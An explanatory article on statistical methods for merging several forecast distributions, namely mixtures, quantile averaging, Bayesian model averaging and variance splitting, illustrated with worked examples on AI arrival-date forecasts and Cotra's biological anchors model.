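# Combining the forecasts of several quantitative models into one distribution: mixtures, Bayesian model averaging and stacking

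## What does it mean to merge several models into one distribution?

Forecast combination turns several forecasts of one quantity into a single forecast. It has a long history in economics and meteorology. For example, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes an equally weighted average of its participants' probabilities for inflation and GDP growth, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022).

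The same problem comes up in forecasts of the arrival date of advanced AI, meaning the year in which AI reaches some stated milestone. A common milestone is transformative AI (TAI), AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Some models derive the date from the amount of computation needed to train such a system. Others extend a trend or reason from how often comparable events have happened. Their answers can differ by decades, and a person who has to plan around the date usually wants one set of probabilities. Producing it requires choosing an operation to combine the models' forecasts and a weight for each model.

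### What one model supplies

A quantitative model of arrival dates seldom names a single year. It has parameters that nobody knows exactly, such as the speed at which computing gets cheaper, and each value of those parameters implies its own spread of dates. The modeller averages over the values, in proportion to how probable each one is given the data so far. The result is the model's predictive distribution. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, writes it as

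p(ỹ | y, M) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ, M) p(θ | y, M) dθ,

where M is the model, θ its parameters, y the data already seen and ỹ the thing still to come. Suppose a model points to 2029 if computing gets cheaper quickly and to 2035 if it does so slowly, and the data leave the two speeds equally likely. Its predictive distribution then gives half its probability to each year.

The examples below use two invented models whose predictive distributions are normal (bell-shaped) curves. Model A's is centred at 2032 with a standard deviation of 4 years, and Model B's is centred at 2060 with a standard deviation of 10 years. Normal curves keep the arithmetic easy but are somewhat unrealistic. Model A puts about 7% probability on years before 2026, which have already passed, and neither model allows for the possibility that the milestone never comes.

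The height of such a curve at a given year is the density, which here means probability per year. A's density at 2032 is about 0.10, so A gives roughly a 10% chance to that one year. B is more spread out and peaks at 0.04. Adding up the density over all dates up to some year gives the cumulative probability, the chance of arrival by then. The 10% quantile is the earliest date by which the cumulative probability reaches 10%, and other quantiles are defined the same way. For A the 10% and 90% quantiles are 2027 and 2037, and for B they are 2047 and 2073. The median is the 50% quantile, so 2032 for A and 2060 for B. AI forecasters have a good reason to report medians rather than means, because a forecast that leaves some probability on "never" has no finite mean arrival date but still has a median as long as "never" gets less than half.

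### The mixture

The usual way to merge the two models is to take a weighted average of their densities:

p(y) = Σ w_k p_k(y), with every w_k ≥ 0 and Σ w_k = 1.

Here p_k is the predictive density of model k and w_k is its weight. Statisticians call the result a mixture or a linear pool, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes it as the prevalent method of combining distributions. The two conditions on the weights ensure that the result is never negative and adds up to one, so it is itself a probability distribution. They also ensure unanimity, which means that where all the models agree on a probability, the mixture gives the same probability.

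With equal weights on A and B, drawing a date from the mixture means tossing a fair coin to choose a model, then drawing a date from that model. Drawing a date from each model and averaging the two is a different operation, and a poor one here, because it would concentrate probability around 2046, a year that has almost no probability under A and is early under B.

A cumulative probability is a sum of densities, so cumulative probabilities average the same way: F(y) = Σ w_k F_k(y). Each row below shows this average.

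| Arrival by | Model A | Model B | Equal-weight mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 31% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 2036 | 84% | 0.8% | 42% |
| 2040 | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| 2046 | over 99.9% | 8% | 54% |
| 2060 | nearly 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2070 | nearly 100% | 84% | 92% |

Means average too, so the mixture's mean is halfway between 2032 and 2060, at 2046. Medians do not. The table puts the mixture's median at 2040, six years before the midpoint of the two models' medians. To see why, write Φ(z) for the chance that a normal variable falls below a point z standard deviations above its centre. The median is the date y at which

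½ Φ((y − 2032)/4) + ½ Φ((y − 2060)/10) = ½.

The two Φ terms have to sum to one, and that happens only when y lies as many standard deviations above A's centre as it lies below B's. Two standard deviations does it: 2032 + 8 = 2060 − 20 = 2040. Because A is the narrower model, two of its standard deviations cover less ground, and the median ends up nearer to A. (Unequal weights would put it somewhere else.)

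The mixture has one peak near 2032, at about 5% per year, and a lower one near 2060, at about 2% per year. Between them the density falls to roughly 0.6% per year around 2043. The median is 2040, shortly before this low point, and A assigns that year a probability of about 1.3% and B about 0.5%. The median of a merged forecast can therefore be a year to which every model in it assigns a low probability. The mixture is also wider than either model's distribution, because the 28 years between their centres add to its spread.

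### Averaging dates instead of probabilities

A forecaster could average quantiles instead of probabilities, by averaging the two models' 10% dates, then their 20% dates, and so on. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) calls this horizontal combining and calls the mixture vertical combining, after the direction in which one averages the two cumulative curves on a graph. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the large difference between the methods with two normal curves of different means and widths. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve with two peaks, while averaging the quantiles of normal curves always gives another normal curve, with a single peak, whose centre and standard deviation are the averages of the originals.

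Quantile averaging A and B with equal weights produces a normal distribution centred on 2046 with a standard deviation of 7. Its mean equals the mixture's, as it always does with quantile averaging, but the two distributions have little else in common. The quantile average assigns a 61% probability to the years from 2040 to 2052, compared with 2% for model A, 19% for model B and 11% for the mixture.

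Quantile averaging has serious defenders despite this objection. *Forecast combinations* reports theoretical and empirical comparisons by Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) and Busetti (2017) that found it the better choice overall. This is partly because mixtures tend to be underconfident, with intervals wider than past outcomes warrant. Fakoor and colleagues are more guarded. They point out that a quantile average is always sharper than the mixture, but that sharpness is a virtue only if the stated probabilities still match how often events occur.

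Whether the mixture's two peaks are meaningful depends on why the models differ. If A and B were two noisy estimates from the same evidence, a date in between would be a sensible guess and the two peaks would be an artefact. If they rest on incompatible assumptions, such as whether present methods are enough for TAI, both models give a low probability to the years in between, and the mixture preserves their disagreement. Rival models of AI arrival seem closer to the second case, though some share much of their evidence. The forms of Bayesian model averaging and stacking that apply to whole distributions both produce mixtures.

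### Where the weights can come from

The mixture formula works with any weights that satisfy its two conditions, so the forecaster needs a separate way to choose them. One way is by judgement, giving more weight to models whose assumptions and evidence seem stronger. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) sets each weight to the posterior probability that the model generated the data, which is the probability the forecaster gave it beforehand, updated by how well it predicted the data. Stacking chooses the weights whose mixture scores best on data not used to fit the models.

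### Scoring a distribution

The log score compares a whole forecast distribution with a single outcome. It is the logarithm of the density (or, for yes-or-no events, the probability) that the forecast gave to what happened, and higher scores are better. A's density at 2035 is 0.075, B's is 0.0018 and the equal mixture's is 0.039. If the milestone comes that year, their scores, using natural logarithms, are −2.6, −6.3 and −3.3. If it comes in 2055 instead, A scores −18.8, B −3.3 and the mixture −4.0.

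The mixture comes second both times, and it stays close to the winner because p(y) is never smaller than w_k p_k(y) for any model k. Its log score is therefore at most −log w_k below model k's, which is 0.69 for a weight of one half. The mixture cannot beat the best model on a single outcome, since an average never exceeds its largest term, but it can beat every model over many outcomes if different models do well on different ones.

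Averaging the log score over what might happen leads to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If f is the true distribution and g is the forecast, it is

KL(f, g) = E[log f(y)] − E[log g(y)],

with the average taken over outcomes drawn from f. In words, it is the average log score lost by forecasting with g when f is true. Take an event whose true probability is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% earns −0.611 on average, since 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3 = −0.611. One who says 50% earns −0.693 and one who says 90% earns −0.765. The KL divergences are the shortfalls, 0.082 and 0.154. Both forecasts miss by twenty points, but the miss towards certainty costs nearly twice as much.

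For the two models of arrival dates, the asymmetry is much larger. Forecasting with B would lose 4.4 on average if A were true, while forecasting with the narrow A would lose 26.2 if B were true. The equal mixture would lose no more than 0.69 in either case.

Nobody knows the true distribution f in practice, but we can still rank forecasts by their KL divergence from it. E[log f(y)] is the same for every forecast, so the forecast with the highest expected log score has the lowest divergence. With enough past outcomes, a forecaster can estimate that expected score without knowing f, by averaging the log score over those outcomes.

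Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, prefer the log score to other scoring rules partly because it is, up to equivalent versions, the only one that is both proper and local. Proper means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and local means that only the density at the actual outcome counts. But the log score penalises a forecast harshly when the outcome falls far into its tails. A's score of −18.8 for an arrival in 2055 depends entirely on how fast a normal curve falls off almost six standard deviations from its centre, and a modeller may have picked that curve for convenience. Weather forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score, which compares cumulative curves. Many consider it more robust.

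### Is one of the models true?

What the weights can mean depends on how the list of models relates to whatever process produces the outcome. Bernardo and Smith, in their 1994 textbook of Bayesian theory, distinguished three situations. As Yao and colleagues restate them:

- M-closed: the true model is on the list, and the only uncertainty is which one it is.
- M-complete: the true model exists but is off the list, and the analyst still works with the listed models because they are easier to compute or to explain.
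- M-open: the true model is off the list, and nobody can write it down, because it is too difficult or because the time, the expertise or the computing power is lacking.

Statisticians do not fully agree on the line between M-complete and M-open. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) draws it according to whether the analyst has formulated an acceptable model of their own beliefs. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (Le and Clarke, 2016) is stricter, reserving M-open for problems in which no true model can even be conceived. Bernardo and Smith's wording is enough for arrival dates, where something will bring about or prevent the milestone but nobody can specify what.

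The M-closed setting is rare. Yao sees little reason to believe that any model, however flexible, reflects the truth, except in special cases such as computer simulations, where the analyst wrote the process that generated the data. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) calls M-open the more realistic setting for economic modelling. A nuclear physics course, Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model averaging*, makes a similar point about its field, where no model represents reality exactly and the hope is that some are close enough to be useful.

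Forecasts of AI arrival are also M-open, more clearly so than nuclear physics. This claim rests on the definitions, because no one can check a list of models against an event that has not happened. A true model of the arrival date would have to be right about how much computation the milestone needs, which research ideas are found and when, how much money investors put in, and what governments permit. No candidate covers all of this, and those in use simplify heavily by design. The case for M-complete is also weak, because it requires a forecaster to have a fuller model that they trust more than the candidates, and they could use that model directly. Yao makes the same point about reference models in general, that anyone who can build a useful one probably has no need to average.

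Under M-closed, a weight of one half on A can mean a 50% chance that A is true. It can't mean that in an M-open problem, because the forecaster already believes that A and B are both false. The economics survey identifies this tension as the main objection to using BMA in M-open problems but, like most of the literature, assumes that users are comfortable with it. Le and Clarke offer a way to interpret the weights without claiming that any model is true. They treat each model as an action one could take in order to predict, and its weight as how much one would rely on that action before seeing the data.

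## How does uncertainty inside one model differ from disagreement between models?

Within-model uncertainty is the spread of a single model's forecast, which comes from its uncertain parameters and from chance, while between-model uncertainty is the spread that comes from disagreement among the models. Both widen the mixture of Models A and B, and it helps to know how much each contributes because they are reduced by different work. Better data on chip prices would narrow the forecast of a model that uses them, but might do little to settle whether present methods can reach TAI at all.

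### Splitting the variance

The variance of a distribution is the average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Suppose model k has weight w_k, mean μ_k and variance σ_k². The mixture's mean is μ = Σ w_k μ_k.

Any variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Under model k, the average of y² is therefore σ_k² + μ_k². The mixture's average of y² is the weighted average of these:

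E[y²] = Σ w_k (σ_k² + μ_k²).

Subtracting μ² gives the mixture's variance:

Var(y) = Σ w_k σ_k² + (Σ w_k μ_k² − μ²) = Σ w_k σ_k² + Σ w_k (μ_k − μ)².

The last step uses the same identity again, this time on the models' means. Statisticians call the result the law of total variance. Its first term is the average of the models' variances, and its second is the variance of their means. For A and B with equal weights:

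- Within models: ½ × 4² + ½ × 10² = 58.
- Between models: ½ × (2032 − 2046)² + ½ × (2060 − 2046)² = 196.
- Total: 254, which is a standard deviation of about 16 years.

Disagreement between the models accounts for 77% of the total. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) interprets a large second term as a sign that the choice of model matters more than the variability within each model. *An ensemble-based approach for multi-fidelity emulation and adaptive sampling* (2026) attributes the first term to a lack of data and the second to structural disagreement. A small second term shows only that the models agree, possibly on a wrong date.

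The split also depends on the weights. For two models with weights w and 1 − w and means d years apart, the between-model term is w(1 − w)d², which is largest at equal weights. Raising A's weight from 50% to 90% reduces the between-model term from 196 to 71 and the within-model term from 58 to 24. The standard deviation falls to about 10 years.

Variance is a crude summary of a distribution with two peaks. A normal curve with the mixture's mean and variance would put 29% of its probability on the years from 2040 to 2052, where the mixture puts 11%. Variance also fails, as the mean does, if the mixture gives any probability to "never". One remedy is to ask about arrival by a particular year. An event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which the same law splits into parts within and between models. For arrival by 2040, A gives 98% and B gives 2%, and disagreement between the models makes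 up 91% of the variance. For arrival by 2030, A gives 31% and B gives 0.1%, and 82% of the variance comes from inside the models, nearly all of it from A. Someone planning for 2030 would therefore learn more from refining Model A, while someone planning for 2040 would learn more from finding out which model is closer to the truth.

### Simulating both levels

Real models of arrival dates seldom have predictive distributions simple enough for this arithmetic, so forecasters simulate them. A simulation that carries both kinds of uncertainty has four steps:

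1. Draw a model, giving each one a chance equal to its weight.
2. Draw values for that model's parameters from their distribution.
3. Run the model with those values, including any chance events it contains, and record the date (or "never").
4. Repeat many times.

The recorded dates are a sample from the mixture. The share dated 2040 or earlier estimates the probability of arrival by then. With 10,000 runs, the sampling error on a probability near 50% is about half a percentage point.

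A simulation should draw a steady but unknown parameter, such as a growth rate, once per run. If it redraws the rate for every simulated year, high and low values cancel out, and the resulting dates look more certain than they are.

Leaving out either level narrows the forecast, as these figures for A and B show:

| What the simulation varies | Standard deviation | 10% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
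| Models, and dates within each model | 16 years | 2029 | 2068 |
| Models only, each fixed at its central date | 14 years | 2032 | 2060 |
| Dates within Model A only | 4 years | 2027 | 2037 |
| Dates within Model B only | 10 years | 2047 | 2073 |

Fixing each model at its central date keeps most of the standard deviation in this example but gives no chance of arrival before 2032, while the full mixture gives about 25%. Running only A or only B misses almost all of the other model's dates, no matter how many runs are added.

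### Inputs that several models share

Suppose two models depend on how many years it takes for the compute available to AI developers to grow tenfold. The first requires three tenfold increases from 2026 and the second requires five. The time per increase is either two years or four, with equal probability. The first model then gives 2032 or 2038, and the second gives 2036 or 2046.

The mixture needs no special handling of the shared input, because each run uses only one model. But to compare the models' dates, a forecaster has to run both with the same draw of that input. The second model's date is then four years later than the first's if growth is fast and eight years later if it is slow. Drawing the input separately for each model would pair slow growth in the first with fast growth in the second in a quarter of the runs. The second model's date would then be two years earlier than the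 first's, which is impossible if both describe the same world.

Within a single model, parameters may also need to be drawn jointly, and here joint draws do change the forecast. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) simulates how AI might automate AI research and how quickly capabilities would grow afterwards. It correlates the parameters for coding ability with those for research judgement. Some other parameters affect progress both before and after automation, so early automation and fast later growth tend to occur in the same runs. In 17% of all simulations, and 35% of those that reach superhuman coding in 2027, progress after automation accelerates at least as sharply as in the team's previous model. Independent draws would weaken this link and understate the chance of both happening together.

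### Draper's oil prices

In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, Draper (1995) argues that a forecast should include both kinds of uncertainty. He separates a model's structure, such as the form of its equations, from the parameters within it. He argues that analysts routinely report uncertainty about parameters, but often search the data for one best structure and then treat it as known to be correct. Doing so sets the between-model term to zero.

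His main example is a forecast of oil prices. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts, who ran ten econometric models under each of twelve scenarios for supply, demand and economic growth. Their report focused on one "reference" scenario. Averaging the ten models under that scenario gives a price for 1986 of about $39 a barrel, with 90% limits of $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13.

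Those limits reflect disagreement among the models but leave out uncertainty about which scenario would occur and how far the price might stray from a model's forecast even under the right scenario. Draper added both, using information available in 1980. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 32% and the others 4% or 8% each, depending on how many unusual conditions they required. He weighted the ten models equally. The forum had not estimated the error of individual forecasts, so he assumed a standard deviation equal to 25% of each forecast. He then drew 100,000 prices across all combinations of scenario and model.

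The resulting distribution had a mean of about $46, a standard deviation of about $30, and 5% and 95% quantiles of $20 and $92. Its variance was 895, of which 354 came from differences between scenarios, 363 from differences between models within a scenario, and 178 from the error of individual forecasts. The original limits reflected only the spread of the ten models under the reference scenario, which had a standard deviation of about $8, or a variance of about 64. *Testing for the Important Components of Posterior Predictive Variance* (2022) extends this kind of split to any number of layers by applying the law of total variance repeatedly. The order of the layers can change the shares but not the total. Draper put scenarios first, so his figure for models includes effects that arise only from particular pairings of model and scenario.

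Even under Draper's wider distribution, the actual price of $13 falls just below the 1% quantile of $14. Draper accepts that this price was unlikely but points out that it was no longer out of the question, and he argues that decision makers who had seen the wider range would have hedged more. That seems right, but a larger variance does not guarantee a wider forecast in the direction that turns out to matter, and here most of the added width was at high prices. Two scenarios in which OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, suddenly loses production capacity had average prices of $82 and $121. Together they had a probability of 8%, but they account for nearly four-fifths of the variance between scenarios and about 70% of the variance between models. The lower 5% limit moved only from $27 to $20.

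Draper's other example is closer to the problem of AI arrival, because it requires extrapolation. Before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in 1986, engineers had data from 23 flights, none launched below 53°F, and the forecast for this launch was 31°F. Draper compared six models of how temperature and other factors affected erosion of the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Five of them fitted the past flights well and were almost indistinguishable over the observed temperatures, but their predictions for 31°F were quite different. Combining the six more than doubled the standard model's variance for the probability of erosion, and about 30% of the combined variance came from disagreement between models. The practical conclusion did not change, because the average probability of erosion was still 88%. Models of AI progress can also fit past data similarly and diverge over the decades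 ahead, so a good fit is weak evidence that between-model uncertainty is small.

### Fixed inputs in the biological anchors model

The best-known model of when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive drew criticism for leaving out part of its within-model uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report combined six biological anchors, estimates based on quantities such as the brain's computation, into a distribution for the compute needed to train TAI. The distribution gave non-negligible probability to values from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ operations. To turn compute into dates, Cotra also had to forecast the price of compute, the efficiency of algorithms and developers' spending, and she used a single best guess for each.

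Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) that the model was overconfident because it treated variables such as the compute-price halving time as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". His own adaptation of the model had the same limitation, and he tried to correct for it by widening his personal forecast by hand. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes a similar objection, while acknowledging that Cotra made modest claims for the model and tested its sensitivity to other inputs. A sensitivity test shows how the dates would change under different assumptions, but it does not include that variation in the headline probabilities.

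As a rough example, suppose that TAI becomes affordable once compute is about 1,000 times cheaper, which takes ten halvings of its price. Cotra assumed a halving every 2.5 years for the next 50 years, so the wait would be 25 years. The comment on her draft cites an estimate of 3.5 years for the preceding decade, which would make the wait 35 years. Treating the two rates as equally likely gives the wait a standard deviation of five years, which a model with a fixed rate would omit. The effect is larger for anchors that require more halvings.

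Hobbhahn's change of mind also suggests that this input was uncertain. In 2022 he expected slower hardware progress than Cotra did. He later decided he had probably been wrong, because his figures did not account for the lower-precision arithmetic and specialised circuits that AI developers use.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) suggests that distributions could have allowed a more formal sensitivity analysis of the forecast, which would have identified the crucial inputs and put more probability on very early dates. This is plausible, since uncertainty about rates of progress allows for faster progress as well as slower. But it would have helped only if the distributions were wide enough to include the algorithmic progress that followed, which was much faster than Cotra had assumed.

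Putting a distribution on every input would still not capture doubts about the model itself. The statistician Jeremy Oakley explains in *An Overview of Structural Model Uncertainty* (2009) that sampling a model's inputs measures uncertainty about the model's *output*, which may differ from the real quantity even when every input is correct. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports the result of running Cotra's model with inputs from superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, who had taken part in a tournament called XPT. The model gave a probability of about 35% for TAI by 2070. When the organisers asked for that probability directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. Part of the gap may come from inconsistent answers, but it suggests that many of the superforecasters did not accept the rest of the model.

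### Turning the choice of model into a parameter

Modellers have some freedom in where they draw the line between the two kinds of uncertainty. A forecaster unsure whether a trend is exponential or faster than exponential can treat these as two models and give each a weight, or build one larger model in which a parameter controls the shape of the trend and give that parameter a distribution. Draper calls the second approach continuous model expansion. It turns the disagreement into within-model uncertainty, and the simulation draws the shape parameter along with the model's other uncertain quantities.

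A simple case is the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Suppose this length has to double ten times before AI can automate coding, the first doubling takes six months, and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. The total time in years is

0.5 × (1 + d + d² + … + d⁹).

With d = 1, growth is exponential and the ten doublings take 5 years. They take 3.3 years with d = 0.9 and 8 years with d = 1.1. A distribution over d covers all three kinds of growth and the cases in between.

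The AI Futures model has a parameter with a similar role. One of its developers found that assuming a purely exponential trend, with the other parameters unchanged, delayed the forecast date for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. A researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, thinks the model is too sensitive to this parameter. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing it alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Expansion makes this kind of dependence easy to find, but the forecaster still has to decide which values are probable.

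Draper thinks continuous expansion is often preferable because it accounts for the whole range of structures in the larger model rather than only the few on a list. The statistician Andrew Gelman agrees, and in *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model* he recommends a "supermodel" that continuously expands the original options, though he admits that he does not usually build one. He also says that averaging or selecting smaller models can work better if the analyst has to use priors that contain little information. With vague priors and few data, it may not be possible to estimate a large model's parameters precisely.

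A. P. Grieve, a statistician in the pharmaceutical industry, disagreed with Draper in the published discussion of the 1995 paper, arguing that some simple models should be considered separately. In a crossover trial each patient receives two treatments in turn, so researchers can compare them within the same person. This works well if the first treatment has no lingering effect. If researchers instead treat the lingering effect as a continuous unknown and average over it, the precision of the result depends on differences between patients, and the trial loses its main advantage. A lingering effect of exactly zero is a serious hypothesis here, but a smooth distribution gives it no probability. The same would apply to d = 1 if a forecaster had a particular reason to expect exactly exponential growth.

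For AI arrival, the greater difficulty is building the larger model. No obvious parameter would turn a model based on compute requirements into one based on how often comparable events have happened, and a value halfway between them might not mean anything. Draper had the same problem with his oil scenarios and had to treat them as a list. Larger models also have drawbacks, and METR warns that complexity can make a model more sensitive to its assumptions, more prone to overfitting and harder to understand. METR's simpler model has eight parameters, while the AI Futures model has 33. Even 33 parameters did not account for unknown flaws or possible shortages of training data, so one of the model's authors moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90% date from 2062 to 2085.

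No expansion can include every possible model. Draper calculates that even ten yes-or-no observations allow a space of possible models with more than 1,000 dimensions, far too many to choose among using the data. He advises adding alternatives that are reasonably probable given the data and would change the forecast substantially. An alternative that gives nearly the same dates as an existing model adds little, however plausible it is.

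## How were the biological anchors merged into one distribution over dates?

In a 2020 report written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, Cotra estimated the year in which a developer could first afford the computation to train a transformative model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, splits her model into two parts. The first uses the mixture of anchors to estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms. The second uses her forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms to estimate when someone will be able to pay for that computation.

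### The six anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, measures computation in floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Three of her anchors, the neural-network anchors, start from the speed of the human brain. They put a transformative model at about 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. (A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much as a person does in one second.) Going by existing neural networks, a model of that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The training compute is then

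operations per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of data points.

The effective horizon length is how long a model has to act before a trainer can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. Cotra estimated the number of data points with a scaling rule of roughly 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8. With a horizon of about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, the central values give 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, which is about 2 × 10³⁵ operations. Cotra used whole distributions for these quantities, and her median for this case is lower, at 3 × 10³⁴.

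The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, and she found everything from one second to several years plausible. She argued that it could be long because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. That ability evolved over many generations, so it might take months or years of behaviour to see which of two similar models learns better. The horizon could be much shorter if human trainers can reward steps that usually lead to good results later, or if long tasks break down into short pieces of reasoning. Cotra divided the range into three anchors of equal width on a logarithmic scale. The three anchors are a single model with one uncertain parameter, the horizon, and their weights are a coarse probability distribution over it.

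The genome anchor assumes a model that runs at the brain's speed but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. It uses a horizon of one to 32 years.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ operations per second by the 10⁹ seconds in 32 years, which gives 10²⁴ operations. She then raised the median about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. The evolution anchor counts the operations performed by all animal brains since the first neurons. She assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the brain of a small worm, which gives 10²⁵ operations per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that adds up to 10⁴¹ operations.

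In the table below, an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Uncertainty about model size and data requirements further widens the distributions for the neural-network anchors.

| Anchor | Median operations | Main source of spread | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | Adjustment with a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude, skewed upwards | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | Horizon from 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% |
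| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | Parameter count, about 3 orders of magnitude either way | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | Horizon from 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | Horizon from 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | Adjustment with a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude, skewed downwards | 10% |
| None of the six | Higher than all of them | Not modelled | 10% |

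Epoch AI's summary gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of the report's own figures.

### How Cotra chose the weights

Before weighting the anchors, Cotra ruled out amounts of computation that developers had in effect already tried. The largest training run of 2019, which produced the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, used about 10²³ operations, so she gave requirements below that a probability of zero. Between 10²³ and 10²⁷ she reduced the probability, by less for larger amounts, reasoning that companies would already have paid for such runs if they had expected large profits. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others less than 5% each.

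Cotra describes this step as a loose approximation to a Bayesian update. An exact update would also multiply each anchor's weight by the share of its probability that survived, then rescale the weights. A lifetime anchor that started at 7% would end at about 5%. Cotra made this adjustment by judgement and counted the evidence as almost a factor of two against the lifetime anchor, which is more than the 30% loss of its probability implies.

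Cotra set most of the weights by estimating the probability that a given anchor, or one requiring less computation, would be enough. She put this at about 90% for the evolution anchor and about 80% for the long-horizon anchor. She gave the three anchors requiring the least computation 35% between them and the medium horizon, which she found most plausible, 30%. That left 15% for the long horizon (80 − 35 − 30) and 10% for evolution (90 − 80). These numbers are soft, and Cotra could see how someone might put the 80% closer to one third.

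An anchor's weight is the probability that it gives the right amount of computation, whether or not developers imitate the biological process. If an unforeseen method turned out to need 10³⁴ operations, Cotra would count that as a success for the medium-horizon anchor.

David Roodman, who reviewed the report in April 2020, objected to its "ecumenical" treatment of the anchors. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* discusses an alternative from Bayesian statistics that multiplies the distributions. For normal distributions, this amounts to averaging their means, weighted by precision (one divided by the variance).

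Mixing the anchors' distributions gives a much wider result than multiplying them. Suppose the lifetime and evolution anchors were normal curves on a logarithmic scale, centred at 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹, each with a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude. An equal mixture would have a standard deviation of 8.2 orders of magnitude. Multiplying them would give a curve centred near 3 × 10³⁴ with a standard deviation of 3.5 orders of magnitude. Multiplying would suit independent measurements of one number, but the anchors are rival answers to which biological process is the right comparison, and they aren't independent, because both rely on estimates of how much computation nervous systems perform. A mixture seems more suitable, though it makes the result depend heavily on the weights.

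### From computation to dates

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent relatively little time on the three forecasts that turn operations into years. As Epoch AI summarises them:

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after a fall of six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country.
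- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

Prices and spending determine a(y), the number of operations a developer can afford in year y. Better algorithms make each operation go further, by a factor g_k(y) for anchor k. The probability of TAI by year y is then

P(T ≤ y) = Σ w_k F_k(a(y) × g_k(y)),

where T is the arrival date and F_k(c) is the probability, under anchor k, that c operations would have been enough with 2020 algorithms. The remaining 10% adds nothing to this sum, because Cotra assumed that TAI would not arrive this century if all six anchors were too low.

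A rough calculation shows how the conversion works. Cotra's report uses about 10¹⁷ operations per dollar for 2020, and the price halves twice by 2025, so a dollar then buys 4 × 10¹⁷. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, the ceiling on spending is $250 billion and grows by 3% a year, and better algorithms halve the number of operations required every 2.5 years from 2025 without limit. A developer can then afford 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. Falling prices, rising spending and better algorithms together multiply this by about 2.5 a year until spending reaches its ceiling around 2042, and by about 1.8 a year after that.

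| Anchor | Year its median becomes affordable | Cumulative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 25% |
| Genome | 2043 | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 2047 | 65% |
| Long horizon | 2060 | 80% |
| Evolution | 2072 | 90% |

These are not Cotra's outputs. They leave out the spread within each anchor and the limits on algorithmic progress, which would delay the anchors that require more compute. Even so, the cumulative weight passes 50% in 2047, not far from the full model's result.

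Epoch AI reports that the full model gives a probability of 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Of the remaining 22 points, 10 are the probability Cotra reserved for the failure of all six anchors, and the other 12 come from requirements within the anchors that stay unaffordable all century. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Sources differ on the model's probability for 2036. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives roughly 15%, a later comparison of forecasts gives 18%, and Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* says only that it is above 10%. As a rough check, Epoch AI puts the probability at about 8% before 2030 and 47% before 2050, and a straight line between those points passes through about 20% in 2036. The true curve may bend, but to reach only 15% in 2036 it would have to rise by about one point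 a year until then and by more than two points a year from then until 2050. So 18% is probably closer to the model's output. Cotra may have rounded her figure, or lowered it because she thought the model overstated the chance of early arrival by leaving out obstacles such as regulation.

### When the order of mixing does not matter

Cotra mixed the anchors' distributions over compute requirements. A forecaster could instead convert each anchor to a distribution over dates and mix those. The two procedures give the same answer if every anchor uses the same forecast of affordable compute and that forecast is independent of the anchors.

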